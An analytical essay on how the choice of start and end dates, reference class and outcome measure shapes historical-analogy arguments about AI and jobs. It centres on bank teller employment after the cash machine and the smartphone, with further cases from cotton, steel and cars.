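# How the choice of end date and reference class changes what past technologies seem to say about AI

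## How arguments from past technologies are built

Economists, bank analysts and AI researchers often use *historical analogies* to forecast the effects of artificial intelligence (AI), arguing that AI will have some effect because an earlier technology had it. These analogies are usually about how many jobs will remain and in which occupations, but people also use them to predict economic growth and how fast a new technology will spread.

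Two current analogies suggest opposite outcomes for AI. Cash machines took over routine work from bank tellers without ending teller jobs, so Schickling, in *Vanguard Chief Economist* (2026), expects today's AI to leave most office work largely intact. Engines replaced working horses after hardly affecting them for a long time, and Jones, in *Horses* (2025), fears a similar fate for people who work with their minds.

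Both authors have the outline of their history right. Schickling, chief economist at the fund manager Vanguard, adds that teller jobs did fall later, once customers could bank by phone, but argues that AI is still closer to the cash-machine stage. Jones, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, saw new colleagues start asking the company's own model most of the questions they used to bring to experienced staff. The two disagree about which technology, and which period of its history, to compare with AI.

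### The form and the choices inside it

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the general form of an argument from analogy. A source resembles a target in some known respects; the source has a further feature; so the target plausibly has that feature too, or one like it. Applied to technologies, the form becomes:

1. Technology X had effect Y on outcome Z over the years T.
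2. AI is like X.
3. So AI will have effect Y on outcome Z.

Listing more resemblances between AI and an earlier technology adds little support for a conclusion unless the resemblances are relevant. The encyclopedia illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Peter Achinstein. The relation "has the same colour as" among swans obeys the same logical rules as "is congruent with" among line segments, but nobody infers that congruent lines occur in groups because swans of the same colour flock together. Mary Hesse, a philosopher of science, therefore required a causal link between the known similarities and the feature that the argument carries over. According to the encyclopedia, her condition is too strict as a general rule because it would exclude analogies in mathematics, but it is hard to do without in arguments about technology and jobs.

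In Schickling's account, cash machines made a branch cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches, and each branch still needed some tellers. This comparison applies to AI only if AI also lowers costs, firms expand as a result, and the expansion still requires the same kind of worker. Jones's argument relies instead on engines having become as good as horses at the work people kept horses for. An AI system could resemble the cash machine in one occupation and the engine in another.

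Qadri, Prabhakaran and Denton (2026), in *AI is (not) the new*, call comparisons that leave the cause unstated "gestalt analogies". Someone who calls AI the new printing press might mean that it spreads text widely, upsets established authorities, or speeds up cultural change, and each meaning supports a different forecast. They also separate structural effects, which follow from how a technology works, from contingent ones, which depend on institutions and choices. Making identical copies possible was a structural effect of the press, while splitting the Catholic Church was a contingent one that also required vernacular translators and protective princes. Schickling's account includes a contingent cause too, an American law of 2000 that gave electronic signatures the same standing as ink and so helped move banking out of branches. A forecaster who expects AI to reduce jobs as teller jobs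 later fell needs to identify some counterpart to that law.

The choice of outcome can determine the conclusion regardless of the end date. *BofA throws cold water on AI apocalypse panic* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports a Bank of America study that counts online shopping among the false alarms, because the United States still has roughly 15 to 16 million retail workers, about as many as in the 1990s. Retail headcount did hold up, but the American workforce grew, so retail's share of all jobs shrank. Measuring hours or wages could lead to yet another conclusion.

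The choice of whom to count also changes the conclusion. According to the same study, agriculture fell from roughly 40 percent of American employment in the early 1900s to 1 percent now. Farm work collapsed, but employment as a whole did not. In the horse argument, the choice is which group to compare today's workers to. Jones compares them to the horses. Comparing them to the horses' owners, many of whom went on to drive cars and tractors, gives an optimistic forecast from the same events.

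### One series, three answers

An *outcome series* is the quantity an author follows over time, such as the number of people employed as tellers. The *observation window* is the years between the comparison's start and end dates. *Year zero* is the event from which the author counts a technology's age, such as its invention or its first mass product. Jones counts engines from 1700, which makes the wait before the horse's decline look very long. Counting from the first mass-produced car would make that wait look short.

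Suppose a machine arrives in year 0, and a census counts the workers in the affected occupation every ten years. In this made-up example, the counts are 100,000, 140,000, 160,000, 120,000 and 70,000.

| Window | Workers at start and end (thousands) | Change | Headline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 0 to year 20 | 100, 160 | +60% | Jobs rose |
| Year 0 to year 34 | 100, 100 | 0% | No change |
| Year 0 to year 40 | 100, 70 | −30% | Jobs fell |
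| Year 20 to year 40 | 160, 70 | −56% | Jobs collapsed |

The figure for year 34 comes from drawing a straight line between the counts for years 30 and 40. Of the ten possible pairs of census years, four show a rise and six show a fall. Every headline is accurate, so an author can report only one of them without misstating a number. Accounts of teller employment differ similarly. Schickling describes it as broadly stable from 1980 through 2010, while Bank of America, in Lichtenberg's account, describes it as increasing.

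The problem gets worse when an analyst uses the window to make a forecast. An analyst in year 20 who sees 60 percent growth over two decades and projects the same again would expect 256,000 workers in year 40, but the actual number is 70,000. In year 20 this was an *unfinished case*, one whose outcome was still changing when observation stopped (statisticians call it right-censored). It is arguably still unfinished in year 40, because the series doesn't show whether the number will settle at 70,000, recover, or fall to zero.

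Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, describe how Theodore Modis, who studies growth curves, fitted an S-curve (slow start, fast middle, levelling off) to internet adoption in the early 2000s. The curve levelled off at about 72 percent of people. American internet use has since reached about 92 percent and is still rising. Modis had offered the number only as a rough notion. An S-curve is a sensible shape for a quantity that cannot exceed 100 percent, but his data covered too little of the curve to show where it would level off. Fisher and Severini count the choice of time frame among three non-technical questions that divide people who expect AI to transform society from people who doubt it.

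Even a well-chosen window measures only change over time, and change over time is different from the effect of the technology. The effect is the gap between what happened and the *counterfactual*, what would have happened without the technology:

effect in year t = observed outcome in year t − counterfactual outcome in year t

Suppose that without the machine the occupation would have grown with the population, from 100,000 workers in year 0 to 160,000 in year 30. The census in year 30 counts 120,000, which is 20 percent more than in year 0 but 25 percent fewer than there would have been without the machine. "Jobs rose" and "the machine destroyed jobs" are then both true. Nobody can observe the counterfactual, so an author has to estimate it, perhaps from places that adopted the machine late, and defend the estimate.

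### The comparison group

So far the argument has used one past technology. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), which examines one popular comparison, cites Zaidi and Dafoe's warning about a sample of one and possible biases in the historical record. With a single case, the frequency of an effect can only be 0 or 100 percent. The usual remedy is to use a *reference class*, a group of similar past cases. The share of those cases in which the effect occurred is the base rate for the forecast.

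Taking the *outside view* means forecasting from such a record instead of from the details of the case at hand. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) illustrates the difference with two forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive. Ajeya Cotra took an inside view by building an explicit model of how AI may develop, while Tom Davidson relied on reference classes in a 2021 forecast.

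The outside view guards against the feeling that one's own case is special, but it requires a reference class, which is also a choice. If twelve past machines each took over part of an occupation's work, and employment in the occupation was lower thirty years later in three of those cases, the base rate of decline is 25 percent. Adding four machines that took over an entire job, all followed by decline, raises the base rate to seven in sixteen, or 44 percent, though nothing about AI has changed. Philosophers call the general difficulty of choosing a class the reference class problem.

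Much of the dispute over the right reference class for AI concerns substitution. A technology *complements* workers when its spread raises demand for their labour, and *substitutes* for them when it lowers that demand. The same line of machines can do both in turn. Dario Amodei writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that better ploughs made farmers more productive, threshing machines then took over parts of the job, and modern combines and tractors left little for people to do. In the middle stage, he notes, machines may do 90 percent of a job while people do ten times as much of the remaining 10 percent.

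If people do a share *h* of the work behind each unit of output, the labour required is *h* times output. When *h* is 10 percent, output has to grow tenfold to keep everyone employed, and when *h* is 1 percent, it has to grow a hundredfold. When *h* is zero, no growth in output is enough. Amodei's middle stage therefore assumes that buyers want ten times as much, which may be true of some products but surely not of others. An observer whose study period ended in that stage could have classified farm machinery as a complement to human labour.

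AI's supporters and critics both often class it as a *general-purpose technology*, one that is used across most of the economy, keeps improving and prompts further inventions. Zeytoon-Nejad (2026), in *AI and the Economy*, lists the steam engine, electricity, the internal combustion engine, computers and the internet as examples. Schickling concludes that fears of widespread job loss are likely overblown because such technologies created industries nobody had foreseen. But the internal combustion engine, which is on the list, also helped replace working horses. Classing AI as a general-purpose technology therefore settles very little about job loss until the author has said whose jobs are at stake.

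People displaced by earlier machines could move to work that the machines did badly, including *new work* (tasks and job titles that did not exist before). Displaced workers would have far less of this work to move to if the machine were a *general cognitive substitute*, a system that can do most mental work, including new mental tasks as they appear. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, expects AI to become a "general labor substitute for humans" that will also be good at the new jobs. If he is right, past general-purpose technologies are much weaker evidence about AI, because none of them could do the jobs it helped to create.

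*Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) puts the break between earlier technologies and AI in a similar place. It says that writing, printing and the internet stored or transmitted the products of reasoning, while agentic AI, which carries out multi-step tasks on its own, can replace inference. The paper still treats the long run of false alarms about earlier tools as informative. That seems right, because a base rate drawn from imperfect comparisons should still move a forecast somewhat, by an amount that depends on how much AI differs from those tools.

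AI systems in December 2026 already do many kinds of mental work, including data analysis, translation, document review and customer service. Amodei reported in January that they were writing all or almost all of the code for some engineers, and by May Lichtenberg was describing agents that rewrite whole codebases and run entire workflows. In mathematics, OpenAI has published ten results with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The programmer Simon Willison puts the cost at under $2,000 each. Hospitals can choose from more than 500 approved AI imaging products, which spot possible tumours, flag urgent scans and help draft reports.

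AI can do a wide range of tasks, but it has not yet replaced whole occupations. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (November 2026) notes that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said ten years earlier that people should stop training radiologists. Demand for radiologists has since risen. The article draws on a book by Luis Garicano, Jin Li and Yanhui Wu, who argue that most jobs are bundles of tasks that must be performed together, so a machine can read a scan without being able to do a radiologist's job. This is a serious objection to forecasts that infer unemployment from ability alone. But the radiology example covers only one occupation over one decade, and the outcome could still change. AI's effect on demand is also hard to isolate, because the country's ageing population needs more scans with or without AI.

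### A claim that can be checked

The argument "Cash machines didn't kill teller jobs, so AI won't kill accounting jobs" is too vague to test. The example below fills in every slot. The teller dates and the cause come from Schickling, but the counterfactual, the base rate and everything about accountants are invented for illustration.

> Between 1980 and 2010, as cash machines spread, the number of bank tellers in the United States stayed broadly stable. It would have been no higher without the machines, because they made branches cheaper and banks opened more of them. When past machines took over some of an occupation's tasks and left the rest to people, employment in that occupation was at or above its starting level thirty years later in three out of four cases. Between 2025 and 2055, AI will take over some of an accountant's tasks, leave the rest to people, and make accounting cheap enough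 that clients buy much more of it. So the United States will probably employ at least as many accountants in 2055 as in 2025.

This version is clumsier than the slogan, but each part of it can be checked separately. Employment statistics can test the teller series. A study comparing banks that installed the machines early with those that installed them late could test the counterfactual, and a historian could dispute the list of machines used to get the three-in-four figure. The abilities of current AI cast the most doubt on the assumption that it will "leave the rest to people" for thirty years. An AI that could replace people across cognitive work would make that assumption false, even if the history of the bank teller is accurate.

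## Choosing the start and end dates, with bank tellers as the example

The United States had about 500,000 bank tellers in 1980, about 550,000 in 2010 and about 339,000 in 2025. The increase between 1980 and 2010 made tellers the best-known example of workers who kept their jobs after a machine took over much of their work. The decline since 2010 complicates that example. People still use it in arguments about AI, and they disagree about what it shows largely because they choose different start and end years.

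### Why tellers survived the cash machine

The standard account is *Toil and Technology* (2015), by the economist James Bessen. American banks rapidly installed cash machines from the mid-1990s, and the machines could do two of tellers' most common tasks, paying out cash and taking deposits. *Toil and Technology* reports that a branch in the average urban market needed 20 tellers in 1988 but only 13 in 2004. Needing fewer tellers made branches cheaper to run, so banks competing for customers opened more of them, and the number of urban branches rose by 43 percent. Tellers also handled less cash and did more relationship banking, the banks' term for getting to know customers, particularly small businesses, and selling them financial products.

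The MIT labour economist David Autor took up the example the same year in *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?* (2015). He reported that teller employment rose from 500,000 in 1980 to about 550,000 in 2010, even though the number of cash machines quadrupled between 1995 and 2010. He was more careful than many who have repeated the story since. He noted that tellers had become a smaller share of American workers and that deregulation had also encouraged banks to open branches, and he warned that the example "should not be taken as paradigmatic".

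Bessen's figures suggest a small fall in urban teller jobs, a less positive result than the story people tell with them. A hundred urban branches with 20 tellers each employ 2,000 people. If the number of branches grows by 43 percent and each branch drops to 13 tellers, the total falls by 7 percent, to 1,859. Branches would have had to increase by 54 percent to keep the total level. This estimate is rough because it applies an average across urban markets to every branch, and national counts for similar years rose slightly. The economics site Econlife (2015) gives 500,000 tellers in 1985 and 527,000 in 2002, and concludes that the cash machine increased the number of tellers. Bessen's conclusion that teller jobs did not disappear is easier to defend.

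The number of jobs the machines eliminated also depends on why the new branches opened. If banks opened them only because the machines made branches cheaper to run, then without the machines there would still have been 100 branches and 2,000 tellers, so the machines eliminated 7 percent of the jobs. If banks opened them only because of deregulation, then without the machines there would have been 143 branches with 20 tellers each, or 2,860 tellers, so the machines eliminated 35 percent. Neither extreme is likely, but the first is an unstated assumption in the popular version of the story. A roughly level headcount is compatible with both.

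### The fall after 2010

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Tellers*, a guide to the occupation last updated in August 2026, puts the number of jobs at 339,200 in 2025. The bureau projects 294,500 in 2035, a further fall of 13 percent. It expects fewer people to visit branches because they can deposit cheques and do other business online. It also expects each branch to need fewer tellers because newer cash machines can issue debit cards or connect a customer by video to a teller elsewhere.

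Government forecasters did not predict this fall. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projected that the number of tellers would grow slightly, from 560,000 in 2010 to 567,300 in 2020, even though it had correctly named online and mobile banking as a reason for weaker demand. In May 2020, it counted 423,570 tellers in its survey of employers. The projection and the survey count tellers slightly differently, but that accounts for only a small part of the gap of roughly 140,000.

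In March 2026 the writer David Oks published an essay about the fall in teller jobs, *Why ATMs didn't kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did*. Oks (2026) accepts Bessen's account of the cash machine but observes that people began repeating it just as it stopped being true. He argues that the cash machine did part of the teller's job inside the branch, so tellers were still useful for the rest, while smartphones took away the customer's reason to go to the branch at all.

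### Three start dates and three end dates

The table below pairs three start dates with three end dates. Lewis (2026), in *The Automated Teller Machine (ATM)*, puts the number of tellers in 1970 at just under 300,000, and the 1980 figure comes from Autor. The rest are official counts. The official count nearest to 2000 is 526,750, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, 2002*.

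| Start | End 2002 (527,000) | End 2010 (560,000) | End 2025 (339,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 (300,000) | +76% | +87% | +13% |
| 1980 (500,000) | +5% | +12% | −32% |
| 2010 (560,000) | n/a | n/a | −39% |

The number of tellers rises from 1970 whatever the end date, but from 1980 it either rises slightly or falls sharply, depending on the end date. The small rises are not very reliable, because the counts come from different sources. *Occupational winners and losers* (Leon, 1982) gives 531,000 tellers for 1980, which would turn the 5 percent rise from 1980 to 2002 into a 1 percent fall.

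The top row is the worst evidence that cash machines were good for tellers, though it looks like the best. Leon, an economist at the Bureau of Labor Statistics, found that the number of tellers grew from 288,000 in 1972 to 531,000 in 1980. So most of the growth between 1970 and 2010 had happened by 1980, when cash machines were still fairly rare. According to Oks, there were 31 machines for every million Americans in 1975 and 1,135 in 2000. Leon attributed the boom to growing suburbs and the spread of branch banking, and thought the machines had apparently just lengthened banking hours. The boom had also begun long before the machines arrived. In the decennial census, the number of tellers doubled during the 1950s and nearly doubled again during the 1960s. Starting the comparison in 1970 therefore makes the last part of this expansion look like an effect of cash machines, which had almost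 nothing to do with it.

Autor has measured the change in teller numbers from two starting points. His article begins in 1980 and finds that the number of tellers grew by 10 percent. The Association for Advancing Automation's *Automation's Historical Trend in Creating More Jobs* describes a talk in which he begins with the first cash machine and finds that the number doubled, from 250,000 to 500,000. Both accounts are accurate, but the second makes the growth look far more impressive.

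Several start dates for the cash machine are defensible. Chemical Bank installed the first American one in 1969. Citibank made its big push in 1977, when, as Oks recounts, customers at a branch in Queens mostly preferred to queue for a teller. Bessen dates the rapid increase to the mid-1990s, and a version of his argument published by the World Economic Forum (2016) dates wide deployment to the late 1990s and early 2000s. The year of invention suits a question about how long a technology takes to matter. To study its effect on jobs, it makes more sense to start when banks had installed enough machines to affect staffing, which rules out 1970.

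Vice President J. D. Vance used the early date when he told Ross Douthat of the *New York Times* that there are more tellers now than when the cash machine was created. Oks quotes him and replies that there are "far fewer". Vance is narrowly right on the official counts. The 339,200 tellers of 2025 are 13 percent more than Lewis's figure for 1970 and 18 percent more than Leon's for 1972. Oks would be right if Vance had said "since 1980" or "since 2010". The graph Oks cites begins in 2000, three decades after the date Vance used.

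Vance's claim is true, but it gives little support to his argument that technology more often helps workers than replaces them. The number of tellers is higher than in 1970 only because it grew during the 1970s, and the gap is shrinking. If the official projection for 2035 is right, there will be about as many tellers then as when the first cash machine opened. Tellers are already a smaller share of the workforce than in 1972. For 339,200 tellers to make up the same share as they did then, total employment would have to be about 96 million, and by Leon's figures it had passed that number by 1980.

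### Counting the same thing throughout

Oks's own figures, which count only full-time tellers, fall from 332,000 in 2010 to 235,000 in 2016 and 164,000 in 2022. They are consistent with one another and show a drop of 51 percent in twelve years. *Splicing*, which means joining figures from different series as if they were one, would give misleading results. Combining the official 560,000 for 2010 with Oks's 164,000 for 2022 would show a fall of 71 percent, while following Oks's 164,000 with the official 339,200 for 2025 would suggest that the number of tellers had doubled in three years.

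Part-time work doesn't explain the whole gap between the two series. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 560,000 tellers in a period when about 27 percent of them worked part time. That leaves roughly 409,000 full-time tellers, well above Oks's 332,000. The two series probably also come from different surveys. Leon's numbers come from interviews with households, and in 1980 they exceeded the census count by about 55,000. Multiplying by a fixed factor can't correct for differences like these, so it is safer to use a single series wherever possible.

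The government's survey of employers makes that possible from 2002 to 2020. It counted 607,960 tellers in May 2007 and 544,150 in May 2011 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Occupational Employment and Wages*, May 2007 and May 2011).

| Start | End 2007 (608,000) | End 2011 (544,000) | End 2020 (424,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 (527,000) | +15% | +3% | −20% |
| 2007 (608,000) | n/a | −10% | −30% |
| 2011 (544,000) | n/a | n/a | −22% |

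The number of tellers rose slightly from 2002 to 2011 but fell 10 percent from 2007 to 2011. The table also gives reason to doubt the usual claim that the decline began in 2010. Oks says that employment was roughly the same in 2010 as in 2007, which may be true of full-time tellers, but employers reported about 64,000 fewer tellers in 2011 than in 2007.

In June 2011, President Obama used cash machines as an example of businesses managing with far fewer workers (Conversable Economist, 2015). Oks calls him wrong, and he was wrong if we look at the previous thirty years. However, teller jobs had been disappearing over the previous four years, probably more because of the recession than because of cash machines.

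Even with the dates fixed, the choice of measure can reverse the answer. Between 1988 and 2004, the number of tellers per urban branch fell by 35 percent, while the national total was stable or rose slightly. As a share of employment, tellers rose from 3.5 per 1,000 workers in 1972 to 5.5 in 1980, by Leon's figures, and Autor noted that the share then declined. Tellers per branch is the right measure of how much labour the machines saved, while the total is better for showing how many people the occupation supports. A school-leaver who wants to know the odds of finding such a job would need the share, or perhaps the number of vacancies. The bureau expects the occupation to shrink over the next decade but still have about 26,800 openings a year, all to replace people who leave.

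### Was it the iPhone?

Oks blames the fall on the iPhone, introduced in 2007, and on the mobile banking that followed. His evidence is mostly about timing. The number of bank branches per person peaked in 2009 and has since dropped by nearly 30 percent. Bank of America closed about 40 percent of its branches between 2008 and 2025, and its chief executive called the iPhone a "game changer". Schickling cites survey figures that fit this explanation. The share of customers who said branches were their main way of banking fell from 36 percent in 2007 to 9 percent in 2025.

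That is plausible, but many other things happened to American banks in those years. Oks also cites a drop in Bank of America's headcount from 288,000 in 2010 to 204,000 in 2018, but those figures cover all the bank's employees, so they are weak evidence about tellers in particular.

Online banking is the most obvious rival explanation, since it existed from the 1990s. A reader commenting on Oks's essay cites Pew Research Center polling that put its use at 44 percent in 2005, and asks why home computers hadn't already drawn customers away from branches. Yet employers added about 81,000 tellers between 2002 and 2007. That favours Oks, because it suggests that banking on a home computer did not have the effect that banking on a phone had later. The evidence isn't conclusive, because those were boom years for lending, and banks that were opening branches to win customers may have hired enough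 tellers to hide an effect that was already under way.

Changes in how banks process cheques weaken the claim that the phone alone caused the fall in teller numbers. Depositing a cheque was one of the last routine reasons to visit a branch. A 2003 American law, the Check Clearing for the 21st Century Act, made it much easier for banks to clear cheques from images instead of moving paper around the country. Without it, a phone photo of a cheque would have been far less useful for making a deposit. But the law had been in force for years while teller numbers were rising, so it can't explain the fall by itself, and the law and the phone seem to have caused it together.

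Deregulation helps explain why teller jobs survived the cash machine, and it may also help explain why teller employment fell later. Once banks were free to open branches, they opened many. In its projection for 2010 to 2020, the Bureau of Labor Statistics noted that some areas had an abundance of banks, and it expected branch growth to slow because of this and changes in the industry. Some of the later closures may therefore have been a correction that would have happened without smartphones. If so, part of the rise before 2010 and part of the fall after it have the same cause, and neither is much evidence about the effects of automation.

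Mergers look like a weaker explanation for the fall in teller employment after 2007. When two banks with branches on the same street merge, they usually close one. But *Commercial banking transformed by computer technology* (Morisi, 1996) describes a wave of mergers and bank failures that followed the deregulation of interest rates in 1980, and teller employment held up through most of it. Blaming mergers for the later fall would require evidence that they became more common after 2007 or that each one began to close more branches.

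The financial crisis probably accounts for some of the early losses. Few people were probably banking by phone in 2008 or 2009, yet the number of tellers had dropped by a tenth by 2011. Oks dismisses this explanation because his series is flat from 2007 to 2010 and because the decline continued after banks had recovered. The second point is a good one, since a recession can't easily explain fifteen years of decline.

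Most of the teller job losses came before the pandemic. Of the roughly 269,000 jobs lost between 2007 and 2025, a little over two-thirds had gone by May 2020. Losses then sped up. Oks describes a collapse during the pandemic from which employment never recovered, and Lewis cites a 15 percent decline between 2022 and 2023, after most branches had reopened. Reluctant customers may have learned to use an app during lockdowns, in which case the pandemic brought forward losses that mobile banking would have caused anyway.

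Mobile banking is still the most likely main cause of the fall after 2011. National data can't confirm this, because phones, image clearing and the aftermath of the crisis reached the whole country at about the same time. Comparing different places would be more informative. If phones caused the fall, teller jobs should have declined sooner in counties that got fast mobile coverage sooner, after allowing for local incomes and the severity of the recession. Comparing towns where a merger closed branches with similar towns where it didn't would help isolate the effect of mergers. Oks observes one such difference between places, that most branch closures were in wealthier areas, where people were more likely to take up digital banking early. This fits his explanation, but wealthier areas may also have had more surplus branches to close.

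### How people use the case in 2026

The optimistic version still circulates. *What Bank Tellers and Radiologists Can Tell Us about Our Job Security* (2026), published by CCIA, a trade association of technology companies, says the number of tellers grew from around 500,000 in the 1980s to nearly 600,000 in 2010, about twice the increase that Autor found. It acknowledges the later decline, which it attributes to mobile banking, but concludes that tellers "didn't disappear" and became relationship bankers. However, about 220,000 of the 560,000 teller jobs that existed in 2010 have disappeared. The government describes the remaining tellers' work mostly as counting cash, taking cheques and recording transactions. Tellers refer customers who want loans to somebody else.

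The evidence also no longer supports the story's claims about pay. Vance said that tellers have pretty good wages relative to other people, and *What Bank ATMs Teach Us About AI*, a syndicated column from Creators, says that pay rose as tellers became more indispensable. In May 2025 the median teller earned $43,030 a year, 16 percent less than the median American worker.

Schickling is more candid about what came later. He ends his period of broad stability in 2010 and treats the fall that followed as a separate disruption with a separate cause. Oks divides the history at the same point. In both accounts, the cash machine automated a task without eliminating the job, whereas mobile banking reorganised the whole service. Both infer that AI will displace few office workers as long as firms only add it to existing jobs.

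Their inference depends on treating the cash machine and the phone as two cases. They could equally be two stages of one case, the automation of everyday banking, and then the lesson is that teller employment was stable for three decades before it fell steeply. One reason to separate them is that a phone removes the trip to the branch and a cash machine usually doesn't. But cash machines also got people used to banking without a teller, and the newest ones are still taking over more of the teller's work. The division is harder to maintain for AI. Oks himself expects that AI, unlike electricity, will eventually be able to create the new ways of working needed to use it fully. A single technology would then pass through both phases, and stable employment during the first would be little reason to expect it during the second.

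Schickling adds that occupations exposed to AI have not seen widespread job losses in the nearly four years since ChatGPT appeared. In 1973, four years after the first American cash machine, banks were still a decade or more from installing the machines in large numbers. AI has spread much faster, so the two four-year periods aren't directly comparable. But teller employment in 1973 was rising quickly for reasons unrelated to the machine, so nobody could have learned much from it about the future of tellers.

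### Rules for choosing dates

The best protection is to fix the dates before looking at the outcome. Someone comparing several technologies might count from the first year in which a tenth of the relevant firms used each one, up to the latest available figure, and accept the result. This is no longer fully possible for tellers, because everyone who writes about them already knows that their number rose and then fell. The next best option is to apply one rule to every technology in the comparison, since a rule that makes the cash machine's effect on jobs look favorable may not do the same for the tractor's.

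The start and end dates should come from events in the technology's history rather than turning points in the outcome data. Citibank's push in 1977 is a good reason to start that year. An imminent fall in teller employment is a bad reason to start in 2010, because a period that starts at a peak can only show a decline. Stopping at a peak because it is a peak is just as unjustified. An author who ends the cash machine's story in 2010 because phones took over needs evidence about phones other than the fall in tellers. Data from before the start date also helps. For a study starting in 1970, the previous few decades of data would show that the number of tellers was already growing fast.

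The window should run to the latest data unless there is a stated reason to stop sooner. When Bessen and Autor wrote in 2015, ending in or around 2010 was reasonable because teller employment had been falling for only a few years. That end date became harder to justify each year. Brookings' *Not all robots take your job, some become your co-worker* (October 2019) still presented tellers as workers whose jobs remained after the ATM had succeeded. By May 2020, there were 30 percent fewer tellers than in 2007.

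Finally, an author should show whether the result changes at neighbouring dates. Moving each end of the window by five years is a quick first check, and testing every reasonable window is more thorough. If the sign changes, as it does between 2002 and 2007, the author should report that employment did not clearly rise or fall. If only the size changes, the author can give a range.

To measure the effect of cash machines on tellers, these rules suggest starting between 1977 and the mid-1990s and ending in 2025. The number of tellers fell about 18 percent from 1977, when the household survey counted 416,000, and roughly a third from 1980, because banks were still adding tellers between 1977 and 1980 in the boom of the 1970s. Either way, the fall came after 2007, and cash machines were probably not the main cause.

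## Judging whether a trend has finished

Teller employment began to fall mainly because a second technology, the smartphone, changed how people bank. Employment can also begin to fall as a single technology keeps improving. American cotton mills, steelworks and car plants added workers for decades as their machinery improved, then shed them as it improved further. Anyone who studied only the first period could have concluded that automation creates jobs in these industries.

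Bessen (2018), in *AI and Jobs*, explains the rise and fall in employment with the *price elasticity of demand*, the percentage rise in the quantity bought when the price falls by one percent. A forecaster who can estimate the elasticity while employment is still growing could anticipate the eventual fall.

### Why the same progress first adds jobs and then removes them

Take a cloth industry with L workers, each of whom makes A yards a year. Total output is

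q = A × L

If mills compete and labour is their main cost, the price of a yard settles at the wage w divided by productivity:

p = w / A

Buyers want D(p) yards at that price, and the mills make what buyers want. So A × L = D(p), and the number of workers is

L = D(p) / A

Now let productivity rise by 1 percent while the wage stays the same. The price falls by about 1 percent, so buyers take ε percent more cloth, where ε is the elasticity. Each yard also needs about 1 percent less labour. Employment therefore changes by ε − 1 percent, or in the notation of calculus:

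d ln L / d ln A = ε − 1

Employment grows if the elasticity is above one and shrinks if it is below one. Bessen estimated this elasticity near the beginning and end of his data for each industry.

| Industry | Early elasticity | Jobs change per 1% rise in productivity | Late elasticity | Jobs change per 1% rise in productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton | 2.13 (1810) | +1.13% | 0.02 (1995) | −0.98% |
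| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | +2.49% | 0.16 (1982) | −0.84% |
| Cars | 6.77 (1910) | +5.77% | 0.15 (2007) | −0.85% |

For larger changes, if the elasticity stays constant, doubling productivity multiplies employment by 2 to the power of ε − 1. That gives about 2.2 times as many workers at cotton's 1810 elasticity and about half as many at its 1995 elasticity. The same calculation for cars in 1910 gives an absurd 55 times as many workers, because the elasticity would have fallen long before productivity had doubled.

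Price cuts raise sales less over time because people buy a product for its most valuable uses first. Bessen points out in *Automation and jobs* that the average adult in the early nineteenth century had one set of clothing, so cheaper cloth met a large pent-up demand. By the middle of the twentieth century most people had full closets, and further price cuts raised sales only a little.

A made-up example shows how this produces a peak in employment. Suppose that at price p, buyers find a share e^(−p) of all possible uses worth paying for. This is one of the simplest demand curves, and its elasticity equals the price. Productivity doubles with each row below, which halves the price.

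| Price | Elasticity | Share of possible uses bought | Workers (first row = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 2% | 100 |
| 2 | 2 | 14% | 369 |
| 1 | 1 | 37% | 502 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 61% | 414 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 78% | 266 |
| 0.125 | 0.125 | 88% | 151 |

Employment peaks in the third row, although an observer at that point could find it encouraging that the workforce has grown fivefold and nearly two-thirds of possible uses are still unmet. Sales keep rising afterwards, but too slowly to make up for the labour saved.

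The history of cotton fits this account better than the alternative, that productivity began to rise faster. Output per hour in cotton textiles grew by an average of 2.9 percent a year between 1820 and 1995, and it did not accelerate much around the time jobs started to disappear. During the nineteenth century, productivity rose nearly thirtyfold and consumption a hundredfold, so the industry needed more than three times as much labour. Bessen therefore rejects the argument that AI must destroy jobs because it is improving quickly. When demand is elastic, faster progress creates jobs faster, although it also brings forward the point at which jobs start to disappear.

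### The view from just before the peak

Lebergott (1966), in *Labor Force and Employment, 1800–1960*, gives the number of wage earners in cotton and steel at ten-year intervals. Bessen's figures for production workers continue both series to 2011. For cars, the table uses the Bureau of Economic Analysis's count of all employees, from *Full-time and part-time employees*.

| Industry | Peak | What an observer had just seen | What followed |
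|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton | 450,000 in 1920 | Growth in every decade since 1840 | 372,000 in 1930, 16,000 in 2011 |
| Steel | 550,000 in 1950 | 47 percent growth in twenty years | 530,000 in 1960, 100,000 in 2011 |
| Cars | 1,310,000 in 2000 | The most jobs since the 1970s | 667,000 in 2009, 989,000 in 2024 |

In each case, it was natural to conclude that the industry could automate and keep hiring. Someone in 1920 who expected cotton to repeat the growth of the previous decade would have forecast about 547,000 workers for 1930, nearly 50% more than the actual number. The car industry also looked healthy in the second quarter of 1998, when it had 1,005,000 jobs according to IndustryWeek's *Motor Vehicle Industry Employment At 20-Year High* (2005), which uses a narrower definition than the table. Within about a decade, car industry employment had halved from its peak.

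Observers could also have declared a trend finished too early. Steel employment fell 18 percent between 1920 and 1930, then grew for another twenty years. By the Bureau of Economic Analysis's older definition, car employment fell 30 percent between 1978 and 1982, but by 1999 it was slightly above its 1978 level. Recessions cause falls like these, and forecasters can mistake them for saturation.

Comparing one peak with the next helps to filter out recessions. The car industry had 1,008,000 jobs at its 1978 peak and 1,022,000 at its 1999 peak, a gain of 1.4 percent in 21 years. Between the low point of 1991 and 1999, the number of jobs grew by 30 percent. An observer in 1999 who compared the two peaks could have inferred that the long expansion was probably over.

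The car case may still not have finished. Employment rose by almost half between 2009 and 2024 but remained a quarter below its 2000 level. A closely related Bureau of Labor Statistics series, *All Employees, Motor Vehicles and Parts*, stood at 965,500 in October 2026.

### What the model leaves out

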